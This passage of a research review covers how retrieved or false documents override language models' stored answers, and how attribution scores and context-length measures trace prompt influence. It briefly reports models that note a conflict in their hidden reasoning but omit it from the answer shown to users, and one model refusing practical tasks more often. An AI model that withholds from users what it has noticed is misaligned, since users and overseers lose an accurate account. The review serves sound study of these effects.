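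Sun and colleagues then added a rationale to each plausible passage, explaining how it contradicted the stored answer. This made the models rely more on the context, so they did better when they had to answer from the passage and worse when they had to answer from stored knowledge.

Adding a rationale also makes a passage longer, so the researchers compared it with repeating the original passage to about the same length. Repetition improved answers from the passage at least as much as a rationale did. When the task called for both answers, the share of errors that gave only the passage's answer rose from 32% to 46% with repetition and to 36% with a rationale. Part of a rationale's influence may therefore come from adding more text in support of the passage's answer. Its content seems to matter too, because rationales drew models away from their stored knowledge more than repetition did.

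The same conflict can distort the measurements, because researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader has its own stored answers. On 50 responses, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with people less (a kappa of 0.79) than the people agreed with each other (0.90). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o rejected a response that matched the reference because it repeated the passage's dangerous remedies, such as motor oil. The researchers switched most of their tasks to multiple choice to avoid this problem.

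### Facts that change or are in dispute

Capitals and film directors rarely change, so they may be a poor guide to the facts people most often look up. Augenstein's finding that false contexts shift models' answers most on unchanging facts comes from *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used edit histories to estimate how changeable each fact is. Their 2,495 "temporal" questions concern facts edited more than once on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and their 2,500 "static" questions concern facts that nobody had edited. Another 694 questions came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed one another's wording.

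For static and temporal facts, the researchers took a Wikipedia passage and replaced the answer with a similar entity. For disputed facts, they used the two competing versions. They tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

Their coherent persuasion score adapts the persuasion score to whole answers instead of first tokens. The model answers each question several times with the context and several times without it, and the researchers group answers that have the same meaning. Each group receives an average token distribution, *p*. The score is then the average divergence over all pairs of groups:

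CP = (1 / RU) · Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ ‖ pᵤ)

where R is the number of groups without the context and U the number with it.

Every pair counts equally, however often the model gave each answer. The score is also positive when a model gives several different answers and the context changes nothing, because groups with different meanings have different distributions. This should raise the scores of facts the model is uncertain about. If those are mostly the changeable facts, the flaw biases the scores against the main result, which is that static facts scored highest.

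Static facts could also score higher because the model starts out more certain of them, so a new answer requires a larger shift in probability. But semantic entropy, the variety of meanings among a model's answers without context, did not reliably predict how far the context would move the model. Marjanović and colleagues suspect that changeable facts are hard to update because the training data contains several competing versions of them. According to Augenstein, changeability was a stronger and more consistent predictor than popularity.

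Jeripity Venkata also tested edit counts on the PopQA questions and found that they had no predictive value, although popularity did. The counts included every edit to a subject's Wikidata entry, even edits unrelated to the fact in question, and most of the facts were stable, such as who directed a film. The result is therefore weak evidence against an effect on facts that do change.

A context can also change a model's answer without containing the new answer. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which a model names a former office-holder although it has also stored the current one. In four open models, putting a date before the question brought out the newer answer in 61 to 81% of these cases. Both answers came from the weights, and the date only affected which one the model gave. Patching a single upper layer changed the answer in 72 to 85% of cases, so which answer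 the model gives depends on something it computes fairly late.

### Retrieved documents and software updates

Researchers usually write or edit the contradicting document themselves. Augenstein describes DRUID, a dataset that instead pairs claims with documents retrieved from the web. These documents rarely contradicted a model's stored answer directly, and models rejected them less often than tests with artificial documents had suggested. Models relied more on fact-checking articles, possibly because these are assertive and direct, and were less faithful to long documents. No single feature reliably predicted when a model would fail to use a document.

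Sun and colleagues cite another study with real documents, in which models also updated their answers more readily than in artificial tests. But the models were more likely to keep a wrong stored answer if the document mentioned it, even in passing. This fits the PopQA results, where models followed a contradiction less often when the text also contained the stored answer. Real documents often mention the old answer, for example when an article on a new prime minister names the previous one.

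Software libraries keep changing after a model's training ends, which regularly creates real conflicts between current documentation and what the model learned. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries for *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They gave 11 models a description of each change and asked for a short program that used the updated function. On average, 74.6% of the programs adopted at least part of the update, and 42.6% of those ran. When the prompt also included the function's full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66.4%. Asking models to reason through the update or to check and correct their code raised it by about another 11 points.

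Only a minority of these failures came from stored knowledge overriding the prompt. Among the programs that did not adopt the update, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left out the new one. Programs that adopted the update but crashed often did so because of wrong parameters. Of the 270 changes, 97 introduced new functions, for which the models had no stored version to override. The models were fairly weak by current standards, and GPT-4o-mini was the only commercial one.

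In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) created a cleaner conflict by inventing the changes. They had three small Llama 3 models solve programming problems, then gave them the same problems again, each with a false notice that a function in their solution was deprecated. All three usually kept using the function. The models were least likely to follow notices about basic operators, which a language would hardly ever withdraw.

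The same models mostly kept their stored answers about world capitals but followed the context about Olympic medal winners. The larger models kept more stored answers on both kinds of factual question, but in programming they followed the notices more often. Repeating a city named in the context is easier than solving a problem without a familiar function, so the smallest model may have ignored the notices partly because it could not write the alternative code.

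### Following a document without believing it

An override is sometimes correct. If a user asks a model to assume that London is the capital of France and then asks for the capital, it should answer "London". Xie and colleagues told their models to answer from the evidence provided, so the low memorisation ratios partly measure how well the models follow instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed nearly every false sentence when it had no instruction about which source to trust, but almost none when told to use its own knowledge. Evidently, it could still retrieve its stored answers after reading a false sentence.

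Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, measured how much of the effect comes from the instruction by changing only the prompt and keeping the questions and false passages the same. The first prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed was correct. The second told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or abstain. On 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 adopted false answers 42.7% of the time with the first prompt and 74.8% with the second. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%.

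Asking a model to check a passage can fail to protect it from false claims, because the prompt also gave the passage priority over the model's knowledge and a well-written false passage can pass a check for coherence. Lai and Huang tested the two instructions separately on 902 questions about later events. Giving the passage priority without asking for a check raised adoption in all five models they tested. Adding the check lowered it again, but for o4-mini only from 97.3% to 95.6%, still above the 82.3% under the original prompt. The prompts also differed in other wording, so these figures don't exactly measure the effect of each instruction.

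GPT-5.1 still had the correct answers stored when it adopted false ones. It answered 552 questions correctly under the original prompt but adopted the false answer when asked to verify the passage. When a third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.1 answered 546 of these questions correctly. The third prompt also left accuracy with true passages almost unchanged, whereas the verification prompt lowered it from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because GPT-5.1 abstained.

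On questions about the later events, the models adopted 72 to 94% of the false answers under the original prompt. Few of these cases can count as overrides, because the models answered at most 10% of the questions correctly without a passage.

A model can follow a document in its answer and also tell the reader that the document is wrong. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) therefore scored separately whether a model did the task, flagged the conflict and corrected the false claim. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B on 86 questions about health, psychology and economics. Each model had to answer every question correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. A language model then wrote false documents supporting a plausible wrong answer.

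On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the models chose the false document's answer in most cases. Across these and two older sets of conflicting documents, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. When models mentioned one, they usually kept the stored answer, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes chose the document's answer anyway. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen also noted conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so a user who didn't see the reasoning could miss a conflict the model had noted.

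The researchers also put the documents in practical requests, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating a personal blog. Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse, while GPT-5.4 was more likely to do the task and correct the claim. Counting only how often each model complied would make GPT-5.4 look more easily misled, even though its readers would get the correction. Only these two models complied less often when more was at stake.

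As the documents became more plausible, the share of the models' responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%. The models themselves rated plausibility, so the ratings may not match what a doctor or an economist would find convincing. The low rate for the most plausible documents may mean that the models missed the errors, or that they detected them but followed their instructions anyway.

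## Which words of the prompt mattered: attribution scores tested by replacement

If a model reads a page of text and then names London as the capital of France, most words on the page probably had little influence on that answer. Token attribution scores each word or sentence of a prompt by its influence on the output. People use these scores to find the passage that led to an answer, shorten long prompts and trace instructions hidden in a document.

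In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) count a part of the prompt as influential if removing it makes the model's response less likely, a standard that much of this research shares. They test attribution scores in two ways. First, they remove the few highest-scoring parts and measure how far the log-probability of the response falls. Second, they remove many random sets of parts, predict each set's effect by adding up the scores, and check whether the predictions rank the sets in the same order as the measured effects. A method that highlights whatever a reader would find relevant can fail both tests.

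### Deletion and replacement

The obvious way to measure how much each word mattered is to delete the words one at a time and rerun the model, but this leave-one-out test takes n extra runs for a prompt of n words. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that if the output changes smoothly enough as words are gradually removed, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, although each run takes more computation.

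Deleting "London" from "The capital of France is London" leaves an unfinished sentence and shifts every later word by one position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids the shift by leaving the word in the text and blocking all attention to it. Replacing the word keeps the sentence whole, but the result depends on the new word. Using "Rome" tests whether the model would follow a different false statement, while using "Paris" tests what happens when the statement is true.

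*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) lists three conventions used across machine learning for removing part of an input: using one fixed replacement, averaging over typical values, or averaging only over values that fit the rest of the input. None is neutral by default, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a neutral replacement may not exist. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing attribution methods only under the same kind of removal.

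Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) show in *Cited but Unused* that the choice of replacement can affect the result. They gave models questions with retrieved passages, changed a value in the passages, usually a date, and checked whether the answer changed with it. Among Qwen2.5-7B's answers that gave either the original or the new value, 4.6% gave the original when the new date was 2 to 5 years away, compared with 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. This may be because an implausible date is easier to reject.

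Copies of the original answer left elsewhere in the prompt can also distort the result. The researchers first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so the right year could still appear in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Changing the titles too roughly halved the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.

Deletion and replacement can give opposite results for the same word. Suppose the prompt correctly states that the capital of France is Paris. Deleting the statement changes almost nothing, because the model has the answer stored, but replacing "Paris" with "London" may change the answer completely. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could give 220 of its answers without any passage, yet 191 of those answers changed to the false value when the passages were changed to state it.

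Leave-one-out scores were therefore poor predictors of which answers would stay the same after the edit. Across six models, they achieved 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite, which fits a simple linear model to the effects of random deletions, achieved 0.51 on the one language model it was tested on.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) created this overlap deliberately by training three models on documents that later appeared in their prompts. After the training, scores shifted downwards for the three methods that track the response's probability. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, since the documents still support the answers. But the lower scores are correct if the aim is to predict the effect of deleting a document, because the model now needs the documents less. Still, a reader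 can't tell from a low score whether a document is irrelevant or repeats what the model knows. When the researchers adapted four attribution methods to make this distinction, the best was right 52% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

### Shapley values and gradients

Testing words one at a time also fails when the prompt repeats itself. Suppose it states twice that London is the capital, and the log-odds of London over Paris are −4 with neither statement and +2 with one or both. Deleting one statement leaves the log-odds at +2, so each scores zero, although together they raise the log-odds by 6.

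Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the parts to the prompt in every possible order:

Shapley value of a part = average, over all orders, of the change in output when that part is added

Here whichever statement is added first contributes 6 and the other 0, so each scores 3, and the scores now add up to the total effect. But each would also score 3 if the model favoured London only when both statements were present, whereas deletion would give each 6. Shapley values divide the credit fairly but don't show whether the parts are interchangeable or depend on each other.

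Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the parts, which means about a million runs for 20 words and about 10³⁰ for 100. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. This predictor finds the places in the context whose preceding text is most similar to the current text, then predicts the next word by a vote among the words that follow those places. The Shapley values are exact for this predictor, but not necessarily close to those of the language model. On one question set with Llama-3-8B, Trinh and colleagues found that TokenShapley's predictions for random deletions had a rank correlation of only 0.12 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for ContextCite. However, this test favours ContextCite, which learns from random deletions.

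Gradients take much less computation, because one backward pass through the network computes how quickly the output would change if each word's embedding changed slightly. But swapping "London" for "Rome" is a large change, and the rate at the starting point may not hold over the whole distance. Integrated gradients, one of the methods in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, so the researcher again has to choose a baseline.

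### Tracing attention back to the words

Attention-based scores need no extra runs, because the model already computes the attention weights when it makes its prediction. The simplest such score is the attention weight from the last position to each word's position. But after a few layers, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words, so the weight doesn't measure attention to that word alone.

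Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the original words. Both use a diagram with one node for each position after each layer. The link from position j in one layer to position i in the next has the weight

c(i, j) = ½ · (attention that i pays to j) + ½ if i = j

with attention averaged over all heads. The extra half represents the residual stream.

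Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights along each route from a word to the answer position, then adds up the products for all routes. Attention flow treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is its attention weight, and the word's score is the largest amount that could flow from it to the answer position.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" marker and measured the effect on the prediction. In the final layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated.) But every position in this model could attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both scores would favour early words in models that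 attend only backwards, as most current language models do.

### The path of least resistance

In October 2026, Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, tested these scores on such models and proposed an alternative. They treat the same diagram as an electrical circuit, in which a link with weight c has resistance 1/c. The resistance of a route is the sum over its links, and only the best route counts:

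RIFT score of a word = 1 / (lowest resistance of any route from the word to the answer position)

One calculation finds this for every word:

1. Start above the last layer. Give the answer position a cost of 0 and every other position an infinite cost.
2. Go down one layer. For each position j, look at j itself and every later position i. Add the resistance 1/c(i, j) to the cost already found for i, and keep the smallest sum as the cost of j.
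3. Repeat down to the input.
4. Divide 1 by the final cost of each word.

On the prompts in the study, this took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread.

Along the best route, information usually stays at the word's own position for some layers, then jumps to the answer position and stays there. Each layer without a jump adds between 1 and 2 to the resistance. The jump adds 2 divided by the attention weight, which is 4 at a weight of 0.5 and 200 at a weight of 0.01. In a model with 28 layers, the other 27 layers add 27 to 54, so the whole route has a resistance of 31 to 58 at a weight of 0.5 and 227 to 254 at a weight of 0.01.

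A weak jump therefore dominates the score. Averaging over heads can make a jump look weak even when one head attends strongly. If one of 16 heads attends only to "London" and the others ignore it, the average weight is 0.0625 and the jump costs 32.

### Why adding up all routes favours early words

A route can move forward in any layer and stop at any position along the way. In a 28-layer model, a route from the token just before the answer position moves once, in any one of the layers, so there are 28 possible routes. From a token 100 positions back, there are about 3 × 10²⁷.

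If every link had the same weight, a word's rollout score would be proportional to the number of routes from the word to the answer position. Its flow score would be proportional to the number of positions from the word to the answer position. The path of least resistance would give every word the same score, because each route has the same number of links.

Links in real models differ, but the advantage of early words remains. All flow to the answer position must enter through the last layer's links. A word can use only the links from its own position onwards, so an earlier word has at least as many available as a later one. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, this limit determined the flow exactly, so a word's score depended on its position and the last layer's attention, regardless of what the word contributed. Across the three Qwen3 models in the study, flow ranked the words exactly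 from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

Rollout also followed position, though less strictly. Jin and colleagues did not test the correction that Abnar and Zuidema suggested for models that attend only backwards, so the results apply to the standard versions.

### How well the best route predicts replacements

The test used three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the 576 prompts were artificial retrieval tasks. In one version, the prompt contained records such as "river: M" among unrelated sentences, and the model had to give the letter that belongs to "river". In a harder version, one record pointed to another, and in a third, the model had to give the first of two conflicting values. The remaining 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

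In each prompt, the researchers chose 12 words and replaced each one twice, with different random words of the same kind. They measured how much each replacement changed the model's preference for the right answer, then averaged the sizes of the two changes. The table shows the average rank correlation of each score with these measured effects, and how well the effects of the two replacements agreed.

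| Task | Prompts | Two replacements agree | Least resistance | Rollout | Flow | Closeness to the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two linked records | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

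Jin and colleagues divided the prompts into nine datasets by model and type of text. The correlation for the path of least resistance ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and the agreement between the two replacements ranged from 0.59 to 0.71. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because the first is for an average of the two replacements, which is less noisy than either alone. Against a single replacement, the score's correlation was 0.48 to 0.63, or 77 to 96% of the agreement between the two. By a rough estimate in the paper, a perfect predictor of the average would reach 0.86 to 0.91, so the score leaves a good deal unpredicted.

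The comparison with the older scores is convincing. The researchers first expected a measure that lets current spread over all routes to work. After it failed on exploratory prompts, they fixed the new method, the baselines and the criterion for success before measuring any effects on fresh prompts. The path of least resistance beat rollout, flow and closeness in all nine datasets. Scoring a route only by its weakest link did about as well in four of them, so the exact resistance formula may matter less than using a single route.

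Much of the correlation comes from separating relevant records from filler. On the artificial tasks, a score that only marked the words of the relevant records reached 0.65 to 0.70, higher than the path of least resistance. Such a score requires knowing the solution in advance, but it shows that a coarse ranking can succeed. On the Wikipedia questions, a similar score reached about 0.6, below the 0.67 and 0.68 of the path of least resistance, so the path of least resistance captured some differences beyond the location of the answer.

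### What the best route leaves unexplained

It is unclear why a single route predicts influence better than all routes combined. If the attention weights stayed fixed and the rest of the network were linear, rollout, which sums over all routes, would be the natural measure. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that content travels through a few strong routes, while the many weak ones mostly add an effect of position.

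Like the persuasion score, the path of least resistance has no direction, and the main test also ignored the direction of each change. When Jin and colleagues took direction into account, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.47. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares attributions across models, reports that attention was uninformative about the direction of an effect. The paper splits the effect of a deletion into the size of the resulting change and how closely that change aligns with the answer. Attention may reflect the size, but attention weights do not show which answer the transported information favours.

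The diagram also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which appear to supply many stored facts. None of the tasks deliberately used a prompt that contradicted a stored answer. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. The study therefore can't show whether the score would identify the words that change a model's answer from "Paris" to something else, especially in a long document.

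### Learning which heads are informative

Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the heads separate instead of averaging them. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a part of the prompt as

score = Σ θ(head) · (attention that the head pays to that part)

where the sum runs over every head in every layer. They learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples. For each example, they hid random halves of the text from attention 32 times and recorded how the probability of the response changed. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes.

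Attention heads differed a great deal in which words they attended to. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a football report and answered that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attended to the lengths of the three field goals, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful signal with the rest.

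AT2 predicted the effects of removals better than average attention or gradients. It did about as well as fitting a new linear model to each response, which takes at least 32 runs to reach similar accuracy. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs, so it saves computation only after roughly 2,000 prompts if the alternative uses 32 runs for each. Once AT2 is trained, scoring takes less than half the time of a single run. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked almost as well as those from the task itself, which suggests that some heads are informative across many kinds of text.

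Of the two attention-based methods, AT2 learns which heads to use but doesn't trace indirect routes through several layers, while RIFT traces those routes without training but averages the heads. Jin and colleagues left trained methods out of their comparison because of the extra training they require, so it isn't known whether AT2 or RIFT better predicts the effect of replacing words in the prompt.

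Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge another limit of AT2. It adds up the effects of separate parts of the prompt, so it can't represent interactions, such as two statements that matter only together. Attention also reflects every likely answer, not only the one the model writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to words that support either.

### When an incidental word decides the answer

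In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues found words whose influence readers would be unlikely to guess. They examined CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes a small system of causes and usually gives the probabilities needed to work out the answer. The researchers deleted one token at a time from some of these questions and ran GPT-5.2 on each version 100 times.

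GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but its accuracy fell to about 0% when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On an almost identical question with different variable names, its accuracy was 8%, and deleting any of several apparently unimportant tokens raised it to nearly 100%.

Deleting information that seems essential often had little effect. When the researchers removed the background conditions and the description of which variables affect which, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities that the calculation requires, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models learned superficial patterns from CLADDER questions in their training data. A simple classifier that used such patterns, including the first two probabilities and the presence of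 certain phrases, answered 87% of the questions correctly.

The word "hard" may not be what mattered, however. Deleting it leaves "-working", which is strange text and may no longer match other mentions of the trait. Replacing "hard-working" with another trait throughout the question would help separate the two explanations. The questions also have only two possible answers, so any change large enough to reverse the model's preference makes a correct answer wrong. Single tokens might matter less when GPT-5.2 reasons first, because its accuracy on this type of question is then 99.1%, compared with 74.9% without reasoning.

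*Surrogate Fidelity* gives another reason to be cautious about single words. The median agreement score between two models' attributions was 0.451 when researchers deleted sentences and 0.168 when they deleted words. A single word's effect may therefore be specific to one model, and is less likely than a sentence's effect to carry over to another.

An accurate attribution score should still give "hard" a high value in the first CLADDER question, because deleting the word changes the answer. A score that highlighted the probabilities instead would look more sensible but would be wrong about this model. Checking whether a score identifies the relevant record, as in the retrieval tasks, is a good test only when the model relies on that record.

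### What a perfect score would not reveal

Like the persuasion score, an attribution score would measure only total effects, even if it predicted the result of every deletion and replacement exactly. It could not show whether the effect of "London" depends on one attention head or could pass through either of two.

A word can also score zero because its effects through different mediators cancel. It might raise London's log-odds by 2 through one head and lower them by 2 through another. Replacing the word would then leave the log-odds unchanged, although disabling either head would change the prediction.

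The path-of-least-resistance calculation also returns the route, which suggests where in the model to look. On the artificial tasks, the best route from the answer word usually jumped at the same depth, layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller Qwen3 models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. Jin and colleagues call this a candidate for the layer where the model reads the answer from the prompt, but they have not tested it by intervention. A direct test would stop the last position from attending to the answer word in that layer alone and measure how much of the word's effect disappears.

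## How far back in the text influence reaches

Outside specially designed tests, many words are easy to predict from very little text. For example, "We met last Thurs" is followed by "day" almost regardless of what came before it. The fact that many models can take in a whole novel at once is therefore little evidence of how much of the novel a typical prediction needs.

### The shortest text that is enough

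Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured this with the minimal context length. It is the length of the shortest stretch of text, counting back from the point of prediction, that satisfies two conditions:

- the model's most likely next token is the one that actually comes next in the document
- the probability of that token is at least 0.2 higher than that of the runner-up

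The researchers first limited the model's attention to the last 32 tokens, then to longer stretches. They left the earlier text in place and blocked attention to it, so the remaining tokens kept their positions.

Here is an invented example from a story in which the next word is "neighbour":

| Text the model can use | "neighbour" | "friend" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 32 tokens | 0.15 | 0.40 | Wrong word |
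| Last 48 tokens | 0.38 | 0.30 | Right word, lead too small |
| Last 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.20 | Right word, sufficient lead |
| All 1,000 tokens | 0.85 | 0.03 | Right word, sufficient lead |

The minimal context length is 64 tokens, but the other 936 tokens still raise the log-odds of "neighbour" over "friend" from 1.0 to 3.3. Minimal context length measures how much text is enough to get the word right, and it can miss influence from further back.

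Vakilian and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 sequences from each of six collections. Contexts were up to 1,000 tokens long for Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages, and 6,000 to 7,000 for government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. About 75 to 80% of predictions needed no more than the last 32 to 96 tokens. For Llama-3-8B, the last 64 tokens were enough for 81% of predictions in news and 78% in Wikipedia, and the last 96 were enough for 75% in government reports. The share of predictions that needed a given length of context fell roughly as a power of that length. It fell less steeply in the long documents, so relatively more of their predictions depended on distant text. The pattern was similar in eight languages and in medical, mathematical and programming texts.

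These shares cover only predictions that the model got right with confidence. The researchers chose this filter to keep the models' weaknesses from distorting a measurement of language. But it favours words that are easy to predict, so it usually keeps the end of a stock phrase and excludes the name of a new character.

The filter also removes cases in which earlier text misleads the model. If a long article states early on that London is the capital of France, the model may predict "London" at a later point where the next word is "Paris". The filter drops this prediction because it is wrong. As a result, the study can detect when distant text helps a prediction, but not when it overrides a correct stored answer.

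A second version of the measure doesn't require the prediction to be right. It looks for the shortest stretch that gives nearly the same probabilities as the full text, and compares the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½ (p + q)

Here p and q are the two distributions, and KL is the divergence used in the persuasion score. The result reaches its maximum, ln 2, only if no token has a positive probability in both distributions. Vakilian and colleagues accepted a stretch of text if the square root of this quantity was at most 0.1 or, in a looser version, 0.2.

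If we group all other words in the example into a single outcome, the model's distributions with 64 and 1,000 tokens of context have a divergence of 0.063 nats, the square root of which is 0.25. So 64 tokens are enough for the model to predict "neighbour", but not to reproduce the probabilities it gives with 1,000.

Short contexts were enough much less often on this test. For Llama-3-8B, at the same lengths as before, the share of predictions that needed no more text fell from 81% to 45% in news, from 78% to 32% in Wikipedia and from 75% to 36% in government reports. Text further back often shifts the probabilities noticeably, even when recent text is enough to pick out the right word.

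Vakilian and colleagues also suspected that models underuse distant text, because most of the predictions they train on don't need it. They tested a correction that compares the model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the last 32 tokens. If the two differ enough, the correction raises the probability of the tokens that the full text made more likely. This improved average answer quality in all 11 combinations of model and question set, apparently because the distant text had moved the predictions in the right direction but not far enough. On questions about stories, Llama-3-8B's score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 24.0 to 32.0.

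### Shuffling and removing earlier sentences

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, July 2026) measured smaller improvements in prediction that may never change the top word. It uses perplexity, the exponential of the average −ln P(actual token). A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts the text as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

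The material was 449 documents in seven languages, including novels, news, talks and conversations. Llama-3.1-8B predicted 30 tokens from the middle of each document, given anywhere from none to 1,024 of the preceding tokens. It then did the same with the preceding tokens in random order. Shuffled words still reveal the topic, so the difference between the two runs isolates the benefit of their arrangement:

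P(d) = (fall in perplexity per added token, original order) − (the same, shuffled order)

where d is the distance of the added tokens from the target. P(d) fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. More precisely, it fell as 1/d^α, and α averaged 1.04 across ten collections, with a range from 0.75 to 1.31. Mistral-7B gave a similar pattern.

If α is 1, a token 500 positions back contributes a tenth as much as one 50 positions back. But there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 positions back as between 10 and 100, so the two ranges contribute equally in total. When Barenholtz used log-probabilities instead of perplexity, however, α averaged 1.18, so the farther range contributes only about two-thirds as much as the nearer one. Each curve covers only seven distances, from about 11 to 724 tokens, so the relation may not hold across a whole book.

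Shuffling sentences without reordering the words inside them mainly reduced the benefit of the last 100 tokens. Further back, the content of the sentences mattered more than their order.

Barenholtz also removed earlier sentences one at a time from 20 novels or stories and 20 talks, all in English. A sentence counted as helpful if removing it raised the target's perplexity. About 90% of sentences within the last 32 tokens were helpful, and the share fell gradually to between 55 and 60% beyond 500 tokens. Apart from distance, a sentence's position made almost no difference. In the film reviews, by contrast, the effects measured by the targeted persuasion scores were strongest at the beginning and end.

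The figure of 55 to 60% is only slightly above chance, because removing an irrelevant sentence still changes the perplexity a little and raises it about half the time. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, found a similarly even split when they doubled the context from about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens in six books. Depending on the model, 53 to 55% of tokens became more likely and 44 to 45% less likely. The average prediction improved, but the researchers suspect that part of the improvement came from the models becoming more confident with longer texts, whether or not their predictions were right.

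These shares also don't reflect the size of each effect. In Barenholtz's test, the five most influential sentences accounted for 30 to 51% of the total positive influence, mostly because they were close to the target.

Barenholtz treats the 1/d relation as a property of human language and uses the models only to measure it. Random sequences with natural word frequencies showed almost no benefit from order, and models trained on DNA or proteins did not show the same regular decline. These controls make it unlikely that the method alone produces the pattern.

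But the study doesn't isolate a model's sensitivity to distant text. P(d) depends both on how much the earlier text reveals about the later words and on how well the model uses it. Even a very sensitive model would gain nothing from a distant paragraph unrelated to the target. Perplexity also depends only on the probability of the words that follow. If a distant statement shifts probability from "London" to "Rome" and the text continues with "Paris", the perplexity stays the same. Measuring the model's sensitivity requires changing a distant word, leaving the rest unchanged, and comparing the probabilities of all possible next words.

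### Changing the first word of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) noted that the shortest reasoning consistently began with words like "To" and "First", and the longest with "Okay" and "Alright". *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) showed that forcing a model to start with one of these words could change the length of its reasoning and its accuracy. "Okay" helped with arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, while "To" worked better for questions like "What is the capital of France?", where long reasoning made the answers worse.

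The first word might have this effect by changing the next sentence, which then changes the one after it. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the first word also has a direct effect. The researchers took the first 200 tokens of a model's reasoning about a school maths problem, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the model then wrote, with the share of correct answers in brackets.

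| Model | "Okay" or "Alright" kept | Changed to "First" | "To" or "First" kept | Changed to "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 (88.6%) | 525 (86.9%) | 48 (74.1%) | 510 (75.4%) |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 (94.8%) | 347 (94.5%) | 43 (82.8%) | 75 (83.0%) |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 (89.0%) | 666 (85.9%) | 47 (54.5%) | 235 (56.3%) |

Few of the short solutions reached 200 tokens, so the last two columns cover fewer and probably harder problems. Comparisons are fair only within each pair of columns.

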